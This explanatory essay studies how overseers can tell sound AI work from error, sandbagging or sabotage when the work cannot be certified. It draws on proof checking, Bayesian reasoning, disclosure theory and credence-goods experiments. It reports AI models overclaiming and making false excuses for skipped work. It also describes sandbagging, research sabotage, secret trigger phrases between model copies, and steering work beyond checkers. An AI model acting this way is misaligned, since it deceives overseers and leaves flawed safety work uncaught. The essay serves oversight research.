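# When AI systems say their work cannot be checked: telling sound work from error, low effort and sabotage

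## What does it mean that correct work cannot be certified?

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, software and research reports, and somebody usually has to check the work before anyone relies on it. A check can fail because the work is wrong, or because the work is right but the check is too weak to confirm it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have long studied this gap between being correct and being confirmed correct. The gap matters for supervising AI because a system that has made a mistake, stopped trying or planted a flaw can say the same thing as a system that has done sound work, namely that the work is correct but nobody can check it.

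A *checker* is any procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work. Examples include a proof assistant (a program that verifies, step by step, a proof in a formal language), a test suite, a human referee, and a second AI system that grades the first. A *certificate* is evidence, attached to the work, that lets a checker confirm that the work is correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the idea with the greatest common divisor, the largest integer that divides two given integers. Suppose a program receives 84 and 30 and returns 6. As a certificate, it also returns the integers −1 and 3, which satisfy −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The checker confirms that 6 divides both inputs and that the equation holds. These two checks prove the answer correct, because any integer that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide −1 ×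 84 + 3 × 30, which is 6, so no common divisor can exceed 6. The user doesn't need to know how the program found its answer or trust whoever wrote it.

If the program returns 6 with a bad pair, such as 1 and 1, the sum is 114 and the checker rejects the result, even though 6 is the right answer. Alkassar and colleagues give the general rule that a rejection means either the output is wrong or the certificate fails to prove it correct.

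A checker is *sound* if it never accepts wrong work, and *complete* if it accepts all correct work. We can measure partial completeness as a percentage, so a checker that accepts 90 of 100 correct proofs is 90 per cent complete. A referee who gives up or a program that runs out of time counts here as rejecting the work, since neither has confirmed it.

| | The checker accepts | The checker rejects or gives up |
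|---|---|---|
| Correct work | Certified work | Correct work without confirmation (a gap in completeness) |
| Wrong work | A flaw that got through (a failure of soundness) | A flaw that did not get through |

Everything in the right-hand column is *uncertified work*. The overseer sees which column a piece of work falls in, but not which row. Soundness keeps the lower-left cell empty, so acceptance by a sound checker settles the question. It does nothing to separate the two cells on the right. (A checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound.)

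In complexity theory, an *interactive proof* is an exchange in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of some claim. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines completeness and soundness for these proofs. Completeness requires that *some* prover can lead the verifier to accept every true claim with high probability. Soundness requires that *no* prover, however powerful, can lead the verifier to accept a false claim except with small probability. Soundness therefore protects an overseer against a hostile author, while completeness guarantees only that a sufficiently able author could have produced a convincing proof of a true claim. If a particular AI system fails to produce one, we can't tell from the definition whether it was unable or unwilling.

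*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory also assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly. Real checkers are less reliable. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to verify the checkers in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, they found an error in one that was supposed to confirm that a set of edges formed a valid matching in a graph. It never tested whether the edges belonged to the graph. An AI grader working near the limit of its competence can both reject good arguments and miss flaws. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports such a case on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, where the grader's accuracy fell nearly to chance. A second checker can check the first, but then the second needs checking too, a regress that *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) discusses at length.

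### How correct work stays uncertified

Correct work can remain uncertified even when a sound checker is available, because nobody has a certificate to give it. Shu and colleagues use the example of two graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. To show that two graphs are the same apart from their labels, one can write down the relabelling that turns one into the other, and anyone can check it. But nobody knows a general form of certificate that would let a checker efficiently verify that two graphs are different. A checker that can ask questions can still test whether they are. It secretly picks one of the two graphs, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one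 in a million. So a claim may be checkable even when there is no written certificate for it. In other cases the obstacle is permanent, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements without a proof.

Correct work can also be impossible to certify because no one can follow the argument for it, even when that argument is complete. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, expect this to happen in AI safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that methods for controlling systems far more capable than people may rely on concepts that people lack, or on rules of thumb that a system has learned from more data than anyone could read. There was an early example in mathematics in 2026,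 when AI systems wrote proofs that readers could not keep up with.

Another obstacle is that people may have no agreed criterion of success. Bowkis and colleagues, who take the idea from the AI researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a range from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, but people can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, hardly anyone can write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people are good at judging whether it is one. Tasks at the difficult end of the range are *hard-to-supervise*, meaning that they lack clear criteria of success and human judgement on them is also systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model reveals about the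 next large one.

The word "systematically" matters in that definition because an overseer could reduce random errors by appointing more referees and averaging their judgments. If the referees all err in the same direction, adding more only increases confidence in the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light waves travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. They could be wrong for a while without lasting harm because later experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that work that looks crisp often involves fuzzy decisions. An AI system that probes another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to read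 an ambiguous transcript, and no test suite covers those choices.

### The Kepler conjecture

Crisp work can also go uncertified if checking it takes too much effort. The best-known human example is the proof of Johannes Kepler's 1611 claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74 per cent of the volume (π/√18). Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in August 1998. It reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to a finite list of potential counterexamples, which computer programs then ruled out one by one.

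Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley had claimed a proof of the conjecture around 1990, and that Hales had published explicit counterexamples to it. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's own proof, while most journals use one to three. Much of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University, according to the editors' foreword quoted in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. In 2002 Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the panel, reported that the referees were 99 per cent certain. They had found no errors but could not vouch for every line of the code. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, wrote to Hales that the referees had not certified the proof and never would, because they had "run out of energy". The journal published it anyway, under a policy acknowledging that the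 computer part might not be checked line by line. The full proof did not appear until 2006.

By then Hales had decided not to rely on the referees. In January 2003 he announced a project to *formalise* the proof, which means translating it into a language a computer can check. Most of the work used a proof assistant called HOL Light. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) explains that the team trusts HOL Light because every deduction has to pass through a core of a few hundred lines of code, which other people have scrutinised closely. The core contains ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. The team finished in 2014. Hales estimates that the formal proof took 20 work years and runs to about half a million lines. A computer can check the main statement in about five hours, but one batch of inequalities takes some 5,000 processor hours.

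MacPherson was right that his referees could not certify the theorem, but it was certified within twelve years. Arguably, certification was always possible in principle. Hales notes that Kepler's conjecture would follow from a slightly modified version of a conjecture that László Fejes Tóth, Gábor's father, made in 1953, and that this modified version belongs to a class of statements that a known algorithm can decide in principle. The algorithm is hopeless in practice on a problem of that size. A claim that a piece of work cannot be checked is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the checker and the amount of effort available. An overseer should expect that some work no one can certify today may be certified later, but that very little work will ever receive 20 years of labour to certify it.

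Hales and his collaborators formalised a heavily revised proof, correcting hundreds of small errors along the way. The most serious error, in the hardest part of the original argument, already had a published correction. They therefore say they cannot assert that the original proof is free of error, although the theorem itself is now certified. Similarly, an overseer who confirms an AI system's conclusion by some other route can rely on the conclusion but still does not know how good the system's own work was.

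### What a plea of unverifiability may cover

Hales's referees had no reason to doubt that he was trying to prove the theorem, but the overseer of an AI system may have to ask whether the system was trying to do its task. A *plea of unverifiability* is a stated or implied claim that a piece of work is correct, or that its author did it fully, but that nobody can check it. The plea may be true and the work correct. The work may also contain an honest error that the system didn't notice. Or the system may have been *sandbagging*, deliberately performing below its ability. It may even have committed *research sabotage*, deliberately making the research reach a wrong result or fail to progress.

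Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system to evaluate a new lie detector for language models. The system reports that the detector caught every lie in 200 test cases, and that nobody can yet test whether it would work on more capable models. The overseer could receive this same report in four situations. The work may be correct, with both statements true and nothing more to find. The system may have made an honest error, overlooking that some of the test cases had leaked into the detector's training data. It may have sandbagged, knowing of a feasible test on a stronger model but not bothering to run it. Or it may have sabotaged the evaluation by discovering a type of lie that the detector misses and leaving that type out of the 200 cases. How likely each situation is depends on facts that the report does not contain.

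A milder form of this difficulty arises in tests of what AI systems can do. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) look for statistical ways to tell whether a system lacks an ability or is performing badly on purpose to avoid deactivation or retraining. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a technique that neuropsychologists use to detect feigned impairment. Someone who does not know the answers to a forced-choice test scores at chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know the answers in order to avoid them. The technique has limits even there, since small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. It also needs an answer key, which nobody has for uncertified work.

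Sandbagging and sabotage are behaviors, whereas *scheming* is the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, which may motivate them. Bowkis and colleagues use this definition but note that some writers reserve the term for systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A scheming system might do flawless work for years, and a system with no hidden objective will sandbag if its user instructs it to. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that honest errors alone could lead a laboratory to deploy a dangerous model if the errors occur where human reviewers are least likely to look.

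*Overclaiming* is presenting work as better or more complete than it is, whether or not the aim is to deceive. Ryan Greenblatt describes a good deal of it in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He draws mostly on his own use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt doubts that intentional sabotage explains the overclaiming, and suspects the cause is training that rewarded models for appearing to succeed.

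Greenblatt's account includes both stated and implied pleas. A stated plea is a sentence such as "this cannot be tested". When an AI reviewer pointed out missing parts of a task, the models in his experiments sometimes replied that the gap was a documented limitation, or that they had no time, even though there was no time limit. He found it hard to tell whether a model believed its own excuses. Still, an overseer can challenge a stated plea by asking which test the system considered and why it would fail.

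An implied plea is harder to examine because the system never claims that checking is impossible. It delivers the work in a form that nobody can check: a long list of completed steps that conveys little about whether the task is done, or a write-up that mentions a skipped step in its limitations section without making clear that the system skipped it. This also happens without bad faith. Hales and Ferguson submitted their proof as five separate papers with inconsistent notation, and they did not want to spend another year rewriting them. In the letter that reported the referees' exhaustion, MacPherson wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have let them reach a definite answer.

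## How suspicious is a missing certificate?

An overseer can sometimes work out how often uncertified work is flawed, even without being able to tell whether a particular piece is. Suppose an AI system delivers 100 results, of which 80 are correct and 20 flawed. The overseer's checker is sound, so it accepts none of the flawed results, and 70 per cent complete, so it accepts 56 of the 80 correct ones. That leaves 44 results uncertified, 24 correct and 20 flawed. An uncertified result picked at random therefore has a 20 in 44 chance of being flawed, or about 45 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before the check.

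Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general form. Let f be the share of all work that is flawed and c the checker's completeness. Every flawed result goes uncertified, which accounts for a share f of the total. Correct results make up a share 1 − f, and a fraction 1 − c of them go uncertified as well. The probability that a result is flawed, given that it has no certificate, is therefore

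P(flawed | uncertified) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − c))

With 20 flawed results in every 100, it varies with completeness as follows.

| Completeness | Flawed results without a certificate | Correct results without a certificate | Chance that an uncertified result is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| 70% | 20 | 24 | 45% |
| 20% | 20 | 64 | 24% |
| 0% | 20 | 80 | 20% |

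A complete checker certifies all correct work, so a missing certificate proves that the work is flawed. If a checker can certify only a fifth of correct work, a missing certificate raises the chance of a flaw from 20 to 24 per cent, which is hardly any evidence. A missing certificate is therefore less suspicious when less of the correct work can be certified, but the work is no safer. Every row has the same 20 flawed results among the uncertified ones, and a weaker checker just leaves more correct results uncertified too.

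The rule is simpler in terms of odds. A missing certificate multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1/(1 − c), which is 10 at 90 per cent completeness, 3.3 at 70 per cent and 1.25 at 20 per cent. The starting odds still matter a great deal. If only 2 results in 100 were flawed to begin with, a missing certificate at 70 per cent completeness would raise the chance of a flaw to just 6 per cent.

The overseer also needs to know the checker's completeness for the particular kind of work being judged. Suppose the 100 results split evenly between software, where the checker can certify 95 per cent of correct work, and research judgements, where it can certify 45 per cent, with 10 flawed results in each half. Average completeness is still 70 per cent, and 44 results are still uncertified. But 10 of the 12 uncertified software results are flawed (83 per cent), compared with 10 of the 32 uncertified research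 judgements (31 per cent). An overseer who applied the overall rate of 20 in 44 (45 per cent) to both would be too trusting of the uncertified software and too suspicious of the uncertified research.

If the overseer accepts all 44 uncertified results, 20 flawed ones get through. Rejecting all 44 keeps those out but discards 24 correct results. The two policies are equally good if one flawed result does 1.2 times as much harm as one correct result does good. At 20 per cent completeness, rejection discards 64 correct results, and the break-even ratio rises to 3.2. The relative harm from a flawed safety evaluation that leads a laboratory to release a dangerous model could easily exceed either ratio, whereas the harm from a flawed suggestion for the next experiment might not.

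### When silence is bad news

The author often decides whether to supply a certificate, though so far we have treated it as something a piece of work either has or lacks. Economists have a theory of what to infer when someone could show evidence but doesn't.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who knows his product's quality and can tell buyers as much or as little as he likes, as long as it is true. His example is a box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says it holds at least six, buyers should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. Buyers therefore assume the worst quality consistent with what he says, and the seller does best by disclosing everything.

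The same reasoning works step by step in a group, a process economists call *unravelling*. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides, Smith imagines students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclose their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has an average of 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by disclosing. Once they do, the employer will assume 2.45, so students between 2.45 and 2.9 disclose too, and so on until only students at the very bottom have nothing to gain.

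In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The same assumption seems sensible for a reviewer who has time for only a few of the test results in a long technical report from an AI system.

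Both results depend on strong conditions. Milgrom concedes that his main model lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Grossman limits his result to claims that are easy to communicate and check. A doctor can easily prove which medical school he attended, but he might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. The shorter claim that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify. When nobody can easily verify quality, Grossman turns to warranties. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, which works only because everyone can see a breakdown. Buyers will distrust a carmaker that offers less than full cover.

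### When there is nothing to show

Unravelling stops if some people have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information that would move their share price, even when disclosing it wouldn't harm the business. In one of his explanations, which Smith works through, some managers have no information to release. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether a manager knows nothing or has bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

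Smith's formula for this model shows how much hiding to expect. If a quarter of the students have no transcript and can't prove that they lack one, students with transcripts stay silent when their grades are below 2.67. These students average 2.33, and those without transcripts average 3.0. The two groups are equally large, so an employer expects a silent student to have a grade of 2.67, and a student with exactly that grade does equally well by disclosing it or staying silent. If only one student in 100 lacks a transcript, the cut-off drops to about 2.18. Fewer students hide their grades, but they outnumber those without transcripts nine to one. As with the checker, silence is more damning when innocent reasons for it are rare, but even a few innocent cases allow some students with low grades to hide them.

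*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a closer parallel to an incomplete checker. A seller has a quality test that is occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so that buyers confuse the bad results with the inconclusive ones and slightly overrate the product.

Evidence can also exist but be too burdensome to show. Smith describes a model by Robert Verrecchia (1983) in which disclosure has a fixed cost. If students lost the equivalent of 0.25 grade points by proving their grades, everyone below 2.5 would stay silent, including students with 2.4 who would have disclosed if it were free. The labour that Hales's team put into formalisation corresponds to this fixed cost.

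Jung and Kwon point out that investors sometimes learn bad news from another source, and managers then release information showing that matters are less bad than feared. Those managers must have been withholding the information. An overseer could watch for the same pattern in an AI system that says no test is possible and then produces one as soon as somebody finds a problem. This would be weaker evidence of withholding, because the system may have devised the test only after learning what to look for.

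### How far the theory fits an AI system

The ban on false statements is the part of disclosure theory that carries over best to AI systems. If the checker is sound, a system can supply a certificate or withhold it, but it can't get a false one accepted. But the checker covers only the certificate. A claim like "nobody can test this on a more capable model" is closer to the ulcer doctor's boast, and disclosure theory gives no reason to believe it.

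The theory's assumption about what the seller knows fits AI systems less well. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but an AI system may not know that its work is flawed, in which case its silence isn't an admission. In the lie-detector example, a system that overlooked the leaked test cases would report its perfect score in good faith, so it would be wrong to read its silence as concealment, even though the work is bad.

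Luck determines whether Dye's managers have information, but an AI system usually has to produce its certificate. If it delivers none, there may be none to find, or the system may have given up after a brief search or never searched. It can't easily prove that a longer search would have failed, just as a manager can't prove his ignorance. But unlike the manager, the system affects how often it has no certificate through its own effort. If it can choose its tasks, that choice matters too, and it may have reasons to prefer work that nobody can check. The completeness figure in the Bayesian calculation then depends on the system's behavior as well as on the field.

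Every seller in these models wants a high price. A system whose training rewarded it for appearing to succeed, as Greenblatt suspects of the AI models he used, would behave rather like one. So would a saboteur, which is trying to get flawed work accepted. But a sandbagging system, which is trying to look less capable than it is, would withhold its best evidence, and an overseer who assumed the worst would reach the conclusion the system was aiming for.

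Grossman's seller discloses because he works out how buyers will interpret his silence. An AI model could learn to disclose without any such reasoning if its training gave uncertified work the lowest reward. It could just as well learn to stay silent if its training rewarded uncertified work as if it were sound. Either habit may carry over to settings where the overseer treats silence differently. An overseer who knows little about a model's training therefore can't assume that the model would have shown a certificate if it had one.

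In Grossman's model, buyers lose nothing by being suspicious of a seller who stays silent, because in equilibrium every seller with something good to show discloses it. But when a checker is only 70 per cent complete, the same suspicion means rejecting 24 correct results in every 100.

### Services that buyers cannot judge

Disclosure theory is about what a seller reveals before the sale, but buyers of some goods and services can't fully judge the quality even after they have paid. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these *credence goods* in 1973. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. A driver can tell whether the car runs but not whether it needed a new gearbox. With some credence goods, such as food sold as organic, buyers can't even tell what they got. One Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor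 or someone in a doctor's family.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested possible remedies in an experiment with 936 students, who played for money as buyers or sellers over 16 rounds. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap or an expensive treatment. A sufficient treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer and an insufficient one nothing. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Sellers posted a price for each, and buyers decided whether to trade without knowing which they needed. The seller then learned what the buyer needed, chose a treatment and charged one of the posted prices. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

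Dulleck and colleagues switched four conditions on or off, which gave 16 versions of the game. Under *liability*, sellers had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. Under *verifiability*, buyers could see which treatment they had received, and sellers had to charge the price for that treatment. The other two conditions let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before and choose among four competing sellers.

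Standard theory predicts no trade when none of these conditions is in place. A selfish seller would always provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Buyers would then gain 5 points on average before paying, so they would pay at most 3, the highest whole number that leaves them better off than staying out. At that price the seller earns 1 point, which is less than the 1.6 from not trading. Theory also predicts that either liability or verifiability is enough to fix this. Without competition or recognisable sellers, the results were as follows.

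| Condition | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Buyers who needed the expensive treatment but got the cheap one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | Not possible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Not possible |

Liability worked about as well as theory predicts, but verifiability made almost no difference. In theory, when verifiability forces sellers to charge for the treatment they provide, they will post prices that earn the same profit on either treatment, which removes the temptation to cheat. Only about 4 per cent of the posted prices fit this prediction. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which earned a seller 4 points on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one.

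This is discouraging for an overseer who hopes to rely on activity logs. A log can confirm that an AI system ran 200 tests, but not that the question needed that many tests or those particular ones. The participants were students playing for a few euros, so their behavior is at best a rough guide to that of AI systems. Still, the experiment shows that a full account of what somebody did can fail to reduce their incentive to do too little.

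Reputation and competition did not fix the problem either. Without liability or verifiability, letting buyers recognise sellers raised trade from 45 to 63 per cent, but sellers cheated on treatment about as often as before. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that buyers may have become too trusting. Competition lowered prices by about two points and increased trade, but did not reduce insufficient treatment overall.

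Even in the version with no safeguards, 27 per cent of sellers provided the right treatment in every round. A buyer who assumed that every seller was dishonest would have been wrong about them. Still, buyers in that version earned only 1 point a round on average and would have done better to stay out.

Liability works only if somebody can verify the outcome, and this limit matters for uncertified work. Dulleck and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where a court can't easily establish whether a patient is still in pain. The buyers in their experiment could at least tell from their own earnings whether a treatment had worked. Without liability, 57 per cent of buyers traded again in the round after a sufficient treatment, compared with 32 per cent after an insufficient one. An overseer who accepts a flawed safety evaluation may learn of the flaw only when the model it cleared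 does something harmful, if at all.

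## Why would an AI system move its work to where it cannot be checked?

Sellers of credence goods take advantage of what buyers cannot judge. An AI system that does research may be able to make its work even harder to judge, because it makes many of the choices that determine whether anyone can check the result. *Steering* means making those choices in ways that put the work beyond every available checker. A system might steer unintentionally because its training rewarded work that merely looked good. A scheming system might steer on purpose because it runs less risk where nobody can grade its work. Removing one of these causes would not necessarily remove the other.

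When the laboratory asks for an evaluation of its lie detector, the system could choose a question that nobody can settle, such as whether the detector responds to what a model "really believes", instead of how many known lies it catches. It could choose a method that nobody can repeat, such as forming an overall impression from reading transcripts. It could choose an answer format that is hard to grade, such as a long essay where a table would have done. Or it could claim that a test on stronger models is impossible. Any of these choices may be right. The question about beliefs may matter more than the catch rate, and some tests are impossible.

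An overseer can't easily check the choices instead. Bowkis and colleagues list deciding which research directions deserve resources as a hard-to-supervise task, and they expect such decisions to pass gradually from people to AI systems. In the early stages of automated safety research, people set the targets and the systems run experiments. Later, the systems propose the directions and invent the measures of success, while people act more like a funder reading reports from grant holders. As this happens, the systems have more opportunity to steer the research, for whatever reason.

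### When training rewards appearance

Developers train a language model partly by grading its attempts at tasks and adjusting it so that highly graded attempts become more likely. Because the adjustment depends only on the grade, if a grader can't tell good work from work that only looks good, training makes both more likely.

From this, Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left in AI research will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. As an invented example, suppose a batch of work contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50. If training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the next batch contains 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, of which reviewers find 9 and miss 41. The number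 of errors found has fallen by 82 per cent, but the number missed has fallen by only 18 per cent. A laboratory that judged its progress by the errors it found would greatly overestimate that progress.

Training reduces the number of missed errors in this example, but it can increase them on hard-to-supervise tasks, where reviewers err in a consistent direction. If physicists of the 1870s had graded an AI system's work on light, they would probably have marked down an answer that left out the aether, and training would have taught the system to include it. More generally, according to a reply in the discussion of Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), evaluators have predictable biases where work is hard to verify, and output that appeals to those biases will sometimes outscore good output.

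Training can push a system towards work that cannot be checked, even if the system has no hidden aim. Suppose it can answer a question in a checkable form, which passes the check 60 per cent of the time, or in an uncheckable form, which graders approve 80 per cent of the time because it reads well. Training on those grades favours the uncheckable form. On harder questions, checkable answers will pass less often, while well-written uncheckable answers may impress graders as much as before, so we should expect this effect to be strongest on the hardest work. Giving uncheckable answers low grades would counter the effect, but it would also teach the system to avoid important questions that have no checkable answer.

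In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tentatively guesses that the overclaiming he saw arose because training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. He also suspects that models learned to avoid thorough tests because failed tests tended to come with low rewards. A similar habit might explain the unfounded claims of impossibility that he reports.

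Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research. AI systems make mistakes that people would not make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, a research agent might save a test for scheming as scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Anyone who noticed this could easily rename the file. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from faint clues, so a model might recognise a test from details that no reviewer would inspect.

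AI systems also produce more research, faster. Even at a constant error rate, this means more errors in total, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will spend less time on each piece of work. More time would not help them check arguments that no person can follow. Once AI systems design their own measures of success, a flaw in a measure will carry over to every later study that optimises for it.

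None of this gives an error rate. Bowkis and colleagues conclude only that reviewed AI research *could* contain more errors than equivalent human research. Human researchers also compete for reviewers' approval, and science still works. But as Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), people often have good evidence that a human colleague is mostly trying to do good research, so they don't rely entirely on the finished paper. Similar evidence about an AI system may be harder to get, and people would then have to rely more on reviewing the paper.

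How much the argument matters also depends on the field. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research. People can judge the first by a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. The second is ordinary empirical science, where experiments and mathematics settle many disputes and people have a fairly strong record of judging the work. The third, which he calls *conceptual research*, includes philosophy and forecasting, where people can only think and argue about the work, and they go on disagreeing. Carlsmith regards much safety research as ordinary empirical science. He counts overall safety strategies, and arguments that a particular system is safe, as conceptual research, which is the kind he worries most about automating.

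*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that overseers can correct any fault they recognise when they read a record of what a system did, but they can't count on recognising faults in a system smarter than they are. It says current models have not really reached that point. That claim may already be out of date in parts of mathematics, given the 2026 proofs that readers could not keep up with.

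Skill at checkable work may not carry over to work that is hard to check. A commenter on Wentworth's essay asked whether laboratories would also test their systems on easily verified problems, such as long-standing puzzles in physics or biology. The reply was that the same systems could make verifiable breakthroughs there and still do poor work on safety, because hard-to-verify problems are a different class and training treats them differently. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about writing. Models write well, but people are good at judging writing and can train models on those judgments. Good prose is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will perform on tasks that people judge badly.

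Commercial pressure might also help, since customers don't want work that only looks finished. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated about a 70 per cent chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought it very likely that similar behavior would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs can't check the answer. If he is right, models will look much better behaved, but the remaining problems will be in the work where they are hardest to detect.

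### Where training has no grip

A scheming system has its own reason to care whether people can check a task. Carlsmith's *no sandbagging on checkable tasks* hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if developers can check whether a model has done a task it is capable of, they can use existing training methods to get the model to do it. The hypothesis covers models that are not wildly superhuman, including models that don't know they have the ability.

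Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model can break into a particular computer. It sets up the computer to show a certain picture only after a successful break-in, so staff can recognize success without knowing how to break in themselves. Each time the picture appears, training strengthens whatever the model did to produce it. A model disposed to hide its skill will find it hard to do so for long, because training gradually changes that disposition.

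Suppose a model could propose methods that would make more capable systems safe but deliberately withholds them, and nobody can tell which proposals would work. The laboratory can then reward only proposals that look promising. The model can meet that standard without revealing its best ideas, so training does not bring out the ability it is holding back.

Being able to check a model's work is not always enough to train it to do the task, either. Training can't strengthen an action that never occurs, so if the model makes only failed attempts at the break-in, the laboratory has no success to reward. People who know how to do a task can solve this problem by demonstrating it and training the model to imitate them. The most likely exceptions to Carlsmith's hypothesis are therefore tasks that people can check but can't do themselves.

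The clearest counterexample is a secret phrase. Suppose a model would start to misbehave badly on reading a certain phrase, which serves as a signal between copies of itself. People could check whether the model has said the phrase by showing its output to another copy and watching what that copy does. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10²⁴ six-word phrases, and if the model never says the right one, training will never discover it. One could call this an ordinary search problem that the model declines to help with, but training would still fail even though the output can be checked. It's an open question whether any real model would have such a phrase.

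A model that holds back must also be confident that nobody else can do the task. If its overseers can do it, or another AI system can show them how, they can train the model on demonstrations and perhaps change the motives it was protecting. The model could be nearly certain that nobody knows its secret phrase, but much less certain that nobody knows a way into the computer. So if models rarely sandbag on checkable tasks, that may be because sandbagging is too risky for them, even where training alone could not elicit the ability. That protection would be less reliable, since it depends on what the model believes about its overseers.

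The hypothesis is hard to test. Researchers often say that a model can do a task if a little training gets it to do so, which makes the hypothesis true almost by definition. It becomes a substantial claim if "can" means that the model would do the task whenever doing so served its own goals, but an overseer who doesn't know those goals can't easily find out whether it would. A failed attempt at training doesn't prove sandbagging, because low-effort attempts often fail for ordinary reasons. Carlsmith treats the hypothesis as unsettled. If it does hold, the range of tasks that can't be checked could shrink over time, because people could get AI systems to do their best on checkable tasks and use those systems to help check others.

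### Would deliberate steering pay?

Carlsmith's hypothesis is about how a model performs a task that somebody has set. In deliberate steering, the system would go further and use whatever freedom it has to choose work that cannot be checked. A saboteur could benefit from this because sabotage on a task with a sound checker leads at best to a rejection, while a flawed result that nobody can check might be believed. Even if somebody found the flaw later, it might look like an honest error.

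But repeated steering leaves a pattern over many tasks. Suppose comparable researchers use an uncheckable method for 30 per cent of a given kind of task, and an AI system uses one for 45 per cent. Over 200 tasks, the system would use an uncheckable method 90 times, where we would expect 60. If the choices are independent, chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in 100,000 cases. Over ten tasks, the expected difference is only one or two choices, which could easily be luck.

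Such a count would not reveal the cause. Training that rewarded work for looking good would produce the same excess of uncheckable work without any scheming. Harder assignments might also produce it, so the comparison has to be with researchers who faced similar questions. Other AI systems trained in the same way may share the habit, so comparing only with them could make it look normal.

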